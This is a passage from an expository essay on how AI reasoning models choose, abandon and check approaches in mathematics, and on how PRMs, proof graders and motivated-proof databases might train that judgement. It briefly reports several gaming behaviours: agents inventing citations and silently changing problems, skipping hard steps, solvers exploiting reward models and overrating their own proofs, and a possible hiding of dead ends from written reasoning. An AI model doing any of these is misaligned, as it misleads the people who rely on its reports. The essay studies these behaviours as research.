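|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Analysing | 31 | 25 | 27 | 23 |
| Planning | 6 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Implementing | 36 | 36 | 34 | 41 |
| Exploring | 9 | 11 | 13 | 3 |
| Verifying | 10 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Answering | 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The smallest copy has less than 1/400 of R1's parameters, but moving about 7% of its text into other categories would give it exactly R1's shares. The larger copy is no closer to R1, also at about 7%. The figure for GPT-4o is about 21%.

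However, the copies are less accurate than R1. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave R1 and the 32-billion-parameter copy 32 attempts at each problem of the 2024 AIME. R1 was right 73.8% of the time and the copy 61.4%. A copy with about a twentieth as many parameters would normally score even lower, but its profile is just as close to R1's.

Through imitation, a model a small fraction of R1's size can therefore reproduce the outward form of R1's reasoning without its competence. Anyone who judged control by these shares would rate all three models about the same. A reward based on the shares would correct little in the smallest copy, which presumably has the most to learn.

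The copies may choose approaches as well as R1 does and be less accurate because they make more mistakes in the algebra. To test this, researchers could have each model choose an approach and give all of the choices to the same strong solver to carry out. One possible clue is that exploring takes up 13% of the text in the smallest copy, 12% in a copy with 7 billion parameters, 11% in the largest copy and 9% in R1. Weaker models may search more because they recognise a good approach less readily, or because they more often fail to carry one out.

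### Dropping approaches too early

Schoenfeld's students failed by sticking to one approach. Reasoning models often seem to do the opposite and leave a promising approach before they have developed it, which Wang and colleagues call underthinking. They studied R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, both available by January 2025. They used another model to divide each response into "thoughts" wherever a word such as "alternatively" marked a real change of direction.

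On average, wrong answers contained 418% more switches than right ones. Hard problems could explain this, since a solver without a good idea has to keep looking. So the team checked whether the abandoned thoughts in wrong answers could have led to the solution. They gave each thought and the correct answer to two models distilled from R1, and counted the thought as correct if either model was fully confident that it could lead to that answer.

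In one response with 25 thoughts, QwQ recognised at the start that two equations described ellipses, which was a workable approach. It left this after 411 tokens (the short pieces of text that models write), produced another 7,270, and guessed. The team's underthinking score for a wrong response is

1 − (tokens up to the end of the first correct thought) / (all tokens),

which here is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. A response with no correct thought scores 0, because the model had nothing worth persisting with.

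More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one thought that counted as correct. Errors in the check could account for much of this figure, because it wrongly accepted about 18% of incorrect thoughts in a test. If such errors were independent, a response with six incorrect thoughts would still have a 70% chance of containing at least one that counted as correct. The judges also had the advantage of knowing the answer, as PRM800K's labellers did.

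The team's intervention is stronger evidence. A language model gives every candidate token a raw score before choosing one. The team subtracted 3 from the scores of words like "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought, without further training the models. This cuts the odds of such a word by a factor of about 20. The table shows the results on the 2024 AIME.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Switching words before | Switching words after |
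|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1 copy, 32 billion | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

QwQ gained almost six percentage points, so some of its switches were probably premature. R1 lost more than half of its switching words but gained only one point, less than a third of a problem on a 30-problem competition. Either most of those words had little effect on accuracy, or the penalty suppressed about as many useful switches as harmful ones, since it applies equally to every approach. Telling R1 not to give up on ideas halfway did not help (72.4%).

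Later work still finds the problem. *SmartSwitch* (2025) reports that underthinking is more frequent on harder problems and in wrong answers. *SteadyThought* (October 2026) describes models that often find a reliable idea early but then keep switching to others. It proposes training models on preferences at the points where they might switch, so that they learn to persist only with promising ideas.

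Frequent switching is not always a mistake. In Vatter's *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, GPT-5 Thinking works on a first-year university problem. Judging by the summaries of its reasoning, it writes a flawed proof, finds the flaw, fails to patch it, scraps everything and succeeds with a different approach. Vatter would expect a human to sense that the first proof was close. But the model usually needs only a couple of minutes for all this, so starting over takes it much less time than it would take a person. Scrapping the proof would show poor control in a student but may be sensible for a solver this fast.

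### Checking after the first answer

Reasoning models often continue long after they have reached an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied this in eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 responses from each. A language model located every point where a response reached a possible answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample. The team counted everything after the first such point as reflection.

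Over 90% of reflections left the answer as it was, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easier problems, where they had less need to. In an extreme case from Li and colleagues' coding, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode spent 56% of its text on verifying for grade-school word problems, compared with 11% for olympiad-level ones.

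A check that confirms a right answer is still useful, so these figures don't show that reflection is worthless. They also exclude the decisions a model makes before it has any answer, which is when it makes most of its choices between approaches.

Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models to imitate correct solutions. They made six training sets of equal total length, cutting each solution off after its first statement of an answer in one set, after its second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. Models trained on the solutions with the most reflection were about four percentage points more accurate than those trained on the solutions with the least. But 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections, so the reflective text hardly taught the models to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues suspect that it helped by showing several routes through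 the same problem.

Some newer models carry information about whether further work will help. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, interrupted the model Nemotron-Nano-8B wherever it wrote "Wait" and made it answer at once. They measured its confidence as the average probability it gave to the tokens of that answer. Continuing often improved the answer when confidence was low but made little difference when it was high. Yet after first reaching 95% confidence, the model typically wrote another 1,766 tokens.

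The team then trained four models, including Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS-20B, to state their own confidence at such points. Although the training did not reward brevity, the models afterwards wrote 10% to 19% less on average, with no significant change in accuracy, and their mix of episodes stayed largely the same. Stated confidence of this kind is closer to monitoring than a remark like "this is getting messy", because it is tied to the benefit of continuing. But it concerns an answer the model already has, and an approach that has not yet produced an answer is harder to assess.

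Outside mathematics, a model can also state a rule while breaking it. In an open-ended task in *Illusions of reflection* (2025), o4-mini said that it must not copy existing test items while choosing one. Models passed more often after reflecting on their failures, but they repeated the same kind of error in 85% of attempts.

### Habits learned from wrong solutions

Imitating the form of good reasoning can still be useful if later training gives it a function. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two small models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out weak, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

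Qwen already tended to check its results and backtrack, and Llama did not. The team also studied two other habits, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed all four habits, trained Llama to imitate the solutions, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

It did equally well when all of the example solutions were wrong, but examples that contained only placeholder text of the same length left it at about 30% to 35%. Neither correct solutions nor extra length explains the improvement, so it evidently came from the habits themselves.

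Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes shows. Once Llama had started to backtrack, some of its backtracking led to right answers, and training reinforced it. After Llama had seen examples of all four habits, training made it backtrack and check more, but set fewer subgoals and work backwards less. Llama learned the form of these habits from the examples, but which ones training strengthened depended on the final results.

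A model's reasoning can also work without the outward form of expert control. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without commenting on its own work. Someone coding the transcripts for evaluative remarks would have recorded less control, although the model had become better at the game.

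Countdown makes backtracking unusually easy to learn because a failed attempt is obvious, as when the result is 280 and the target is 32. A mathematician halfway through a long calculation gets no such signal. The experiment therefore supports teaching a solver to abandon failed attempts before training it on results, but it provides much less evidence about recognising an approach that is going to fail.

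### Mathematicians' comments on two models from 2025

Expert readers can notice poor choices that episode labels miss. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the mathematics of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers, xAI and Google, paid for the reviews, but Epoch AI kept editorial control.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* describes a strong preference for long calculations, which it calls grinding. In one problem, the parabola y = x² − 4 turns by 60° around the origin, and the solver has to find where the two curves meet in the fourth quadrant. Grok 4 and other models wrote down the equation of the rotated curve and ended up with

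3x⁴ + 2√3 x³ − 25x² − 6√3 x + 40 = 0.

A shorter solution uses the parabola's symmetry, which makes rotating it by 60° equivalent to reflecting it in the line y = −√3 x. The reflection leaves any point where the parabola crosses that line in place, so the point lies on both curves. The x-coordinates of these points satisfy x² + √3 x − 4 = 0, which is one of the two quadratic factors of the long equation.

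The reflection is more elegant, but choosing the long calculation is not necessarily bad judgement. A model that rarely makes algebra mistakes may be more likely to succeed with it. Scientific American reports that in a test called First Proof, an AI system solved a research problem using a strategy that the people who posed it had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

For Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili tried the model on eight problems from his own research. On one that had only recently been solved, it proposed a plausible strategy and correctly identified the main obstacle. Ivanisvili doubted that its ideas for overcoming the obstacle would work, but considered the outline meaningful progress. Another mathematician, Dan Romik, asked for a report on a famous open problem, including promising new approaches. He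 found the survey of earlier attempts helpful, but the report contained no original ideas.

Epoch AI also gave Deep Think a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A snail has to cross a board with hidden monsters, returning to the start whenever it meets one, and the question is how many attempts guarantee success. The answer, surprisingly, is 3. Deep Think gave this answer in four of ten tries, but its reasoning was wrong each time. It described two attempts and then argued abstractly that a successful third must exist, without saying what the snail should do.

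These reviews are a poor guide to what models can solve now. Deep Think scored 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a newer version of that tier in 2026. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a previously open problem and several other models could then solve it too. These results show that models now find a workable approach far more often, but not how many poor ones they tried first or why they dropped them.

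### Abandoned plans and missing hard steps

Developers who run recent models on open problems have seen more of this process. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes seven ways agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google failed at research-level proofs. These include inventing citations and changing the problem without saying so, but two of the seven directly concern control.

One is abandoning plans when a step gets difficult. The models tended to switch to an entirely different strategy, and over many rounds this became a "random walk through proof space". An and colleagues say that the models could not tell a fixable error from a fundamentally flawed approach. Wang and colleagues found very similar behaviour, called underthinking, in models from early 2025 on much easier problems.

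The models also avoided the hard part. They often recognised what they had to prove, but passed over it with words like "clearly" and gave long proofs of routine facts. Such a proof might look well balanced when coded by episode, because the labels record what kind of work a sentence does, not whether it addresses the difficulty.

The QED system is designed to supply the missing control from outside. One agent divides the problem into precise intermediate claims and marks the hardest. Another, the prover, writes the proof, and others check it. If the proof fails, a regulator agent decides whether to repair it under the same plan, revise the plan or start again with a new one. The prover must also tag every original, non-routine step and write it out in full.

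QED solved 5 of 18 research projects that experts had proposed, and the experts accepted the proofs as correct and original. An and colleagues also tried simpler arrangements on two of the five, both in probability. GPT-5.5 Pro made five single attempts at each problem, and all ten left out essential steps. A version of QED without separate planning kept changing its strategy and never completed either proof. Without the tags, the prover worked out the easier half of the argument, a lower bound, but only sketched the harder upper bound.

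Two problems are too few to measure how much each part of the system contributes, and the team chose them because the full system had solved them. But in one of the two successful runs, GPT-5.5 played every role, including the regulator, so QED did not need a stronger model there to decide when to keep a plan. A model may be able to tell a fixable error from a hopeless approach when that is its only task, yet fail to do so while writing a proof.

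## Feedback that gives reasons: critiques, rubrics and ranked approaches

A step score comes without a reason. Suppose a PRM gives a low score to the step in the tan 100° + 4 sin 100° problem that leads back to the original expression. A mathematician could explain in one sentence whether the step contains an algebra mistake or uses an unhelpful identity. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, so the solver has no basis for choosing whether to check its work or try something else.

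Researchers have tried several ways of keeping such explanations. Language models write critiques of individual steps, experts grade whole proofs against a rubric, and a group in Cambridge is preparing to collect proofs that show the reason for every move. All of these formats can include comments on the choice of approach, but the critiques and rubrics used in training deal almost entirely with correctness.

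### Critiques of single steps

Most of the PRMs in earlier experiments returned a number straight away. A generative PRM first writes its reasoning about a step, then gives a verdict. Zheng and colleagues explain that the score is often the probability the PRM assigns to "yes" rather than "no" at the end of this reasoning.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, built a PRM that also writes a short program to check each step. They print its critique of an attempt to simplify

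cos 54° cos 4° − cos 36° cos 86°.

The solver had replaced cos 86° with sin 2°. The PRM at first accepted this, because cos(90° − x) = sin x. But the program's output showed that the two values differ, and after some confused reasoning the PRM concluded that 86° is 90° − 4°, so the replacement should have been sin 4°.

This critique specifies exactly what the solver should fix. But if the solver had instead replaced cos 4° with 1 − 2 sin² 2°, a program would have confirmed that the step is correct, even though it only makes the expression longer.

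The labels for training this PRM initially did take progress into account. Zhao and colleagues used rollouts to estimate the chance of success before and after each step, and labelled a step positive if the chance after it was at least 80% of the chance before. In the earlier example of two openings, the weak solver's chance goes from 0.16 to 0.30 with opening A and to 0.02 with opening B, so A would be labelled positive and B negative, while rollouts from the stronger solver would reverse these labels.

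The next stage removed much of this information. Another language model, QwQ-32B, wrote the critiques for training and was instructed to judge only whether each step was correct. The team discarded every solution in which its verdict on any step differed from the rollout label, which removed about 51% of the data. Opening B is a correct step, so the verdict would differ from the weak solver's rollout label, and the team would discard the example.

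The method worked well for finding errors. The table shows scores on ProcessBench, which Zhang and colleagues at Qwen also used to test how well models find the first wrong step.

| PRM | Error-finding score |
|---|---:|
| Same training data, verdicts only, 7 billion parameters | 60.0 |
| Qwen PRM, 7 billion | 73.5 |
| GenPRM, 7 billion, one critique per step | 75.2 |
| Qwen PRM, 72 billion | 78.3 |
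| GenPRM, 7 billion, average of eight critiques | 80.5 |

Written reasoning accounts for most of the gain, as a version without programs still scored 78.8 with eight critiques. Under a stricter standard of progress, which counted a step as positive only if it preserved all of the chance of success, the score with one critique fell from 75.2 to 72.3. This is unsurprising on a test of correctness, since the estimated chance of success can fall after a correct step, if only through noise.

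The critiques also helped solvers revise their work. Two solvers initially averaged 45.7% on four sets of problems. After three rounds of revision, they averaged 51.5% with GenPRM's critiques and 46.1% with their own. The solvers could evidently use the reasons, at least to correct mistakes.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a PRM using about 8,000 human step labels from PRM800K, roughly 1% of the dataset. They had a language model critique solutions from the dataset and kept 1,000 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. Training on these critiques raised a 14-billion-parameter model's scores on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench from 72.8 to 87.3 and from 67.8 to 85.7. The scoring seems more lenient than in the table above, since random guessing gets 39.1 and 32.7. When the team instead selected critiques only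 by whether they judged the final answer correctly, the resulting PRM was much worse, even with almost twice as many critiques.

PRM800K's labellers had also recorded whether a correct step was a good thing to try or merely harmless, but Khalifa and colleagues asked only for "correct" or "incorrect". Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, likewise merged the positive and neutral labels, so only errors counted. They had a model write ten critiques of the same step and treated disagreement between the verdicts as a sign of the model's uncertainty.

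Khalifa and colleagues describe two weaknesses that would be serious in a PRM meant to judge promise. The scores cluster near 0 and 1, but judging promise requires distinguishing a 40% chance of success from a 10% chance. The PRM also becomes more likely to mark steps incorrect once it has marked an earlier one incorrect, so it might penalise a solver who abandons a failed attempt.

None of these generative PRMs learned to assess whether a correct step was worth taking. The format would allow such an assessment, but the instructions did not include it. Zheng and colleagues mention BiRM, a PRM that estimates both whether the steps so far are correct and how likely the solver is to succeed later, but they class it with the PRMs that return scores without written reasoning.

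### A grader for finished proofs

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when it trained R1 to reason, because solvers exploited them. But a proof often has no final answer for a program to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a language model to grade proofs without a reference solution, then used the grader to train a solver.

The team collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

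The grader writes an analysis of the proof and then a score. As long as it kept to the required format, its reward in training was

1 − |grader's score − expert's score|.

This meant the grader could be rewarded for a wrong criticism. If an expert gives a proof 0 because its induction step fails, the grader earns the full reward for also giving it 0, even if it reports an arithmetic error that does not exist. Anyone using that analysis to repair the proof would look in the wrong place.

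Experts therefore also rated the grader's analyses, and a checking model was trained to predict their ratings. The team multiplied the grader's reward by the predicted rating, so the grader received little or no reward for a correct score if its analysis invented faults. On held-out proofs, the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the scores remained equally accurate. But these ratings came from the same checking model used in the reward, so experts might have seen a smaller improvement.

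The solver learned to grade itself as well. It had to write a proof and then an analysis of that proof, and its reward was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

The quality of the self-assessment depends on how close the solver's own score is to the grader's and on whether its criticisms are accurate. If a proof deserves 0, a solver that claims it is perfect earns nothing, while one that correctly explains the fatal error earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Before this training, the solver tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws.

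As the solver improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the grader needed new examples to keep finding them. The team had the grader analyse each new proof many times and used the second check to confirm or reject the grader's criticisms. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score passed the check, that score became the label. If no criticism passed, the proof got a 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

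For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the highest-scoring proofs in response to the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. Its Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Experts graded the final proofs, so the model had not merely learned to write proofs that its own grader would score highly.

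The rubric is for finished proofs and has no criterion for the choice of approach. In the triangle problem from DeFranco's study, one attempt might restate the goal as cos A > 1/2 and stop, while another might argue from the order of the sides and claim to be complete. Both would probably get 0, although the first approach leads to a short proof and the second doesn't lead to a proof at all.

This can matter during the search, because the model continues with the highest-scoring attempts. It could drop a sketch that has the right idea but a large gap, and keep a polished proof that nobody can repair. Still, the written criticisms help the solver more than the score alone would, because they show where the argument fails. The solver needs that information to decide whether to repair the proof or start again.

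### Proofs that show where the ideas come from

A grader of finished proofs cannot reward good decisions that the proof leaves out. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers argued in *Creating a database of motivated proofs* (September 2025) that the same omission makes published mathematics poor training data. Papers often introduce definitions and lemmas that seem to come from nowhere and turn out to be useful much later. A language model often imitates this style when a problem is too hard for it, producing a surprising object and a false argument that the object does what the proof needs.

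A motivated proof contains no steps that seem to come from nowhere. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) traces the idea to Pólya in 1949 and recommends it as a blueprint for training data. In philosophy, *Motivated Proofs* (2019) proposes that readers of such a proof must, among other things, be able to identify the task of each step.

Gowers wants a stricter definition, in which a proof is motivated if a fixed set of standard moves can generate it. In *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, Gowers (2022) had already set out to find a finite set of moves that covers every proof a human would call motivated. His group is building a platform where contributors can enter such proofs only by selecting expressions on the screen, clicking buttons, choosing from short menus and accepting obvious suggestions. They cannot type in any mathematics, so anything new in the proof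 has to come from the current state of the problem.

One of the standard moves is to leave an object undefined and work out what it would have to satisfy. This move can explain the substitution that solved tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The solver had reached

(2 sin 20° − cos 10°) / sin 10°.

Writing 20° as 30° − 10° looks like a rabbit, because 30° appears nowhere in this expression. But the denominator is sin 10°, so it would help to remove the cosine from the numerator. The solver can write 20° as c − 10° without yet working out c. Then

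2 sin(c − 10°) = 2 sin c cos 10° − 2 cos c sin 10°.

The cosines cancel if 2 sin c = 1. That holds for c = 30°, and 30° − 10° is indeed 20°.

A step label could mark the substitution as correct, or even as useful. The motivated version also shows how a solver could have found it, with reasoning that could be used on other problems. Schoenfeld's experiment with seven students offers some support for this kind of training, because the students who read notes on when to use a method applied it to a new problem and the others did not.

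Some moves require a judgement about what is obvious. Gowers suggests that a known theorem counts as obvious if it is among the first things ChatGPT proposes when someone describes the goal without giving the answer away. For example, when he asked how to prove that a function takes the value 1 somewhere, its second suggestion was the intermediate value theorem. This standard will shift as models improve, and a stronger model might suggest a "rabbit", a step with no apparent motivation. He plans to have human moderators check the entries.

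The group hoped to have about 1,000 proofs by September 2027 and planned to use them to train AI. In March 2026, Gowers still called the platform "very preliminary" (*Towards a database of motivated proofs*, 2026), and the summary of that talk mentions no model trained on the proofs. The benefit for AI is a plausible hypothesis until someone trains such a model.

The database will also be limited as a source of control because its entries will be successful proofs. They may give a model many reasons for making a move but few examples of sensible moves that failed, and it would need both to learn when to stop.

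### Charging for dead ends

In his 2025 post, Gowers expected models trained on conventional data to struggle with research-level problems. By August 2026, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten open problems, so models have made a lot of progress without motivated proofs. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, he called these results "extraordinarily impressive" but thought models still lacked a "nose", a sense of when one is getting somewhere and when to abandon a branch. This is close to what Schoenfeld called control.

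According to The Next Web, he gave two reasons why this sense may not emerge on its own. Published proofs leave out the failed attempts, and a system fast enough to try everything has little incentive to choose carefully. He suggested penalising models for exploring too many dead ends.

For example, suppose approach A has a 60% chance of success, approach B independently has a 30% chance, and the solver has time to try both. It succeeds 72% of the time whichever it tries first, so rewarding only the final result gives it no incentive to start with A. If each failed approach reduces the reward by 0.1, the expected reward is 0.652 when the solver starts with A and 0.622 when it starts with B. This penalty gives the solver an incentive to learn which approach is more promising, and it requires no expert labels.

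The penalty also discourages approaches that are unlikely to work. With a penalty of 0.1 per failure, an approach is worth trying only if its chance of success is above about 9%. On a hard research problem, every available approach may fall below that, and the solver would do best to give up without trying any. A smaller penalty on harder problems would help, but someone would have to set it. The solver could also avoid the penalty by exploring dead ends but leaving them out of its written reasoning.

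### AI judges in place of experts

Experts could also rank approaches directly, by saying which of two looks better. Zheng and colleagues give the standard way to turn such comparisons into scores. A reward model gives each option a score, f(u) and f(v), and predicts that the expert will prefer u with probability

1 / (1 + e^(f(v) − f(u))).

If u leads by one point, the predicted probability is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the experts' choices as well as possible, and the scores can then serve as rewards.

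Strong mathematicians have little time for labelling, so AI judges that share their preferences would be useful. DeepSeek's results suggest that AI can take over much of the grading of competition proofs. But checking a written argument is a different task from predicting which of two unfinished approaches will work.

In mathematics, researchers can test such predictions more strictly than by checking whether experts agree. They could show mathematicians and AI judges the same two unfinished attempts, ask which one a particular solver should continue, and then run the solver many times from each to see which leads to more successes. An AI judge that had learned to estimate promise would sometimes disagree with the experts and be right, instead of imitating them and repeating mistakes such as a preference for familiar methods.

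On research problems, success is usually too rare for such a count. Mathematicians' reports of working with models are therefore useful, though less systematic. According to The Next Web, Gowers said that GPT-5.6 Pro often gave him approaches that looked promising but failed under scrutiny. The model would output a claim to have reduced the question to a narrower one, which sounded encouraging until it had happened five times without obvious progress. An AI judge that rewarded such claims would train solvers to make more of them.

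Rollouts also cannot measure whether a problem is worth solving, which the mathematicians interviewed about their research considered before choosing one. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, stress that checking a proof by computer does not establish that it addresses the intended problem or contributes anything new to mathematics. They treat originality and significance as separate matters that call for expert review.
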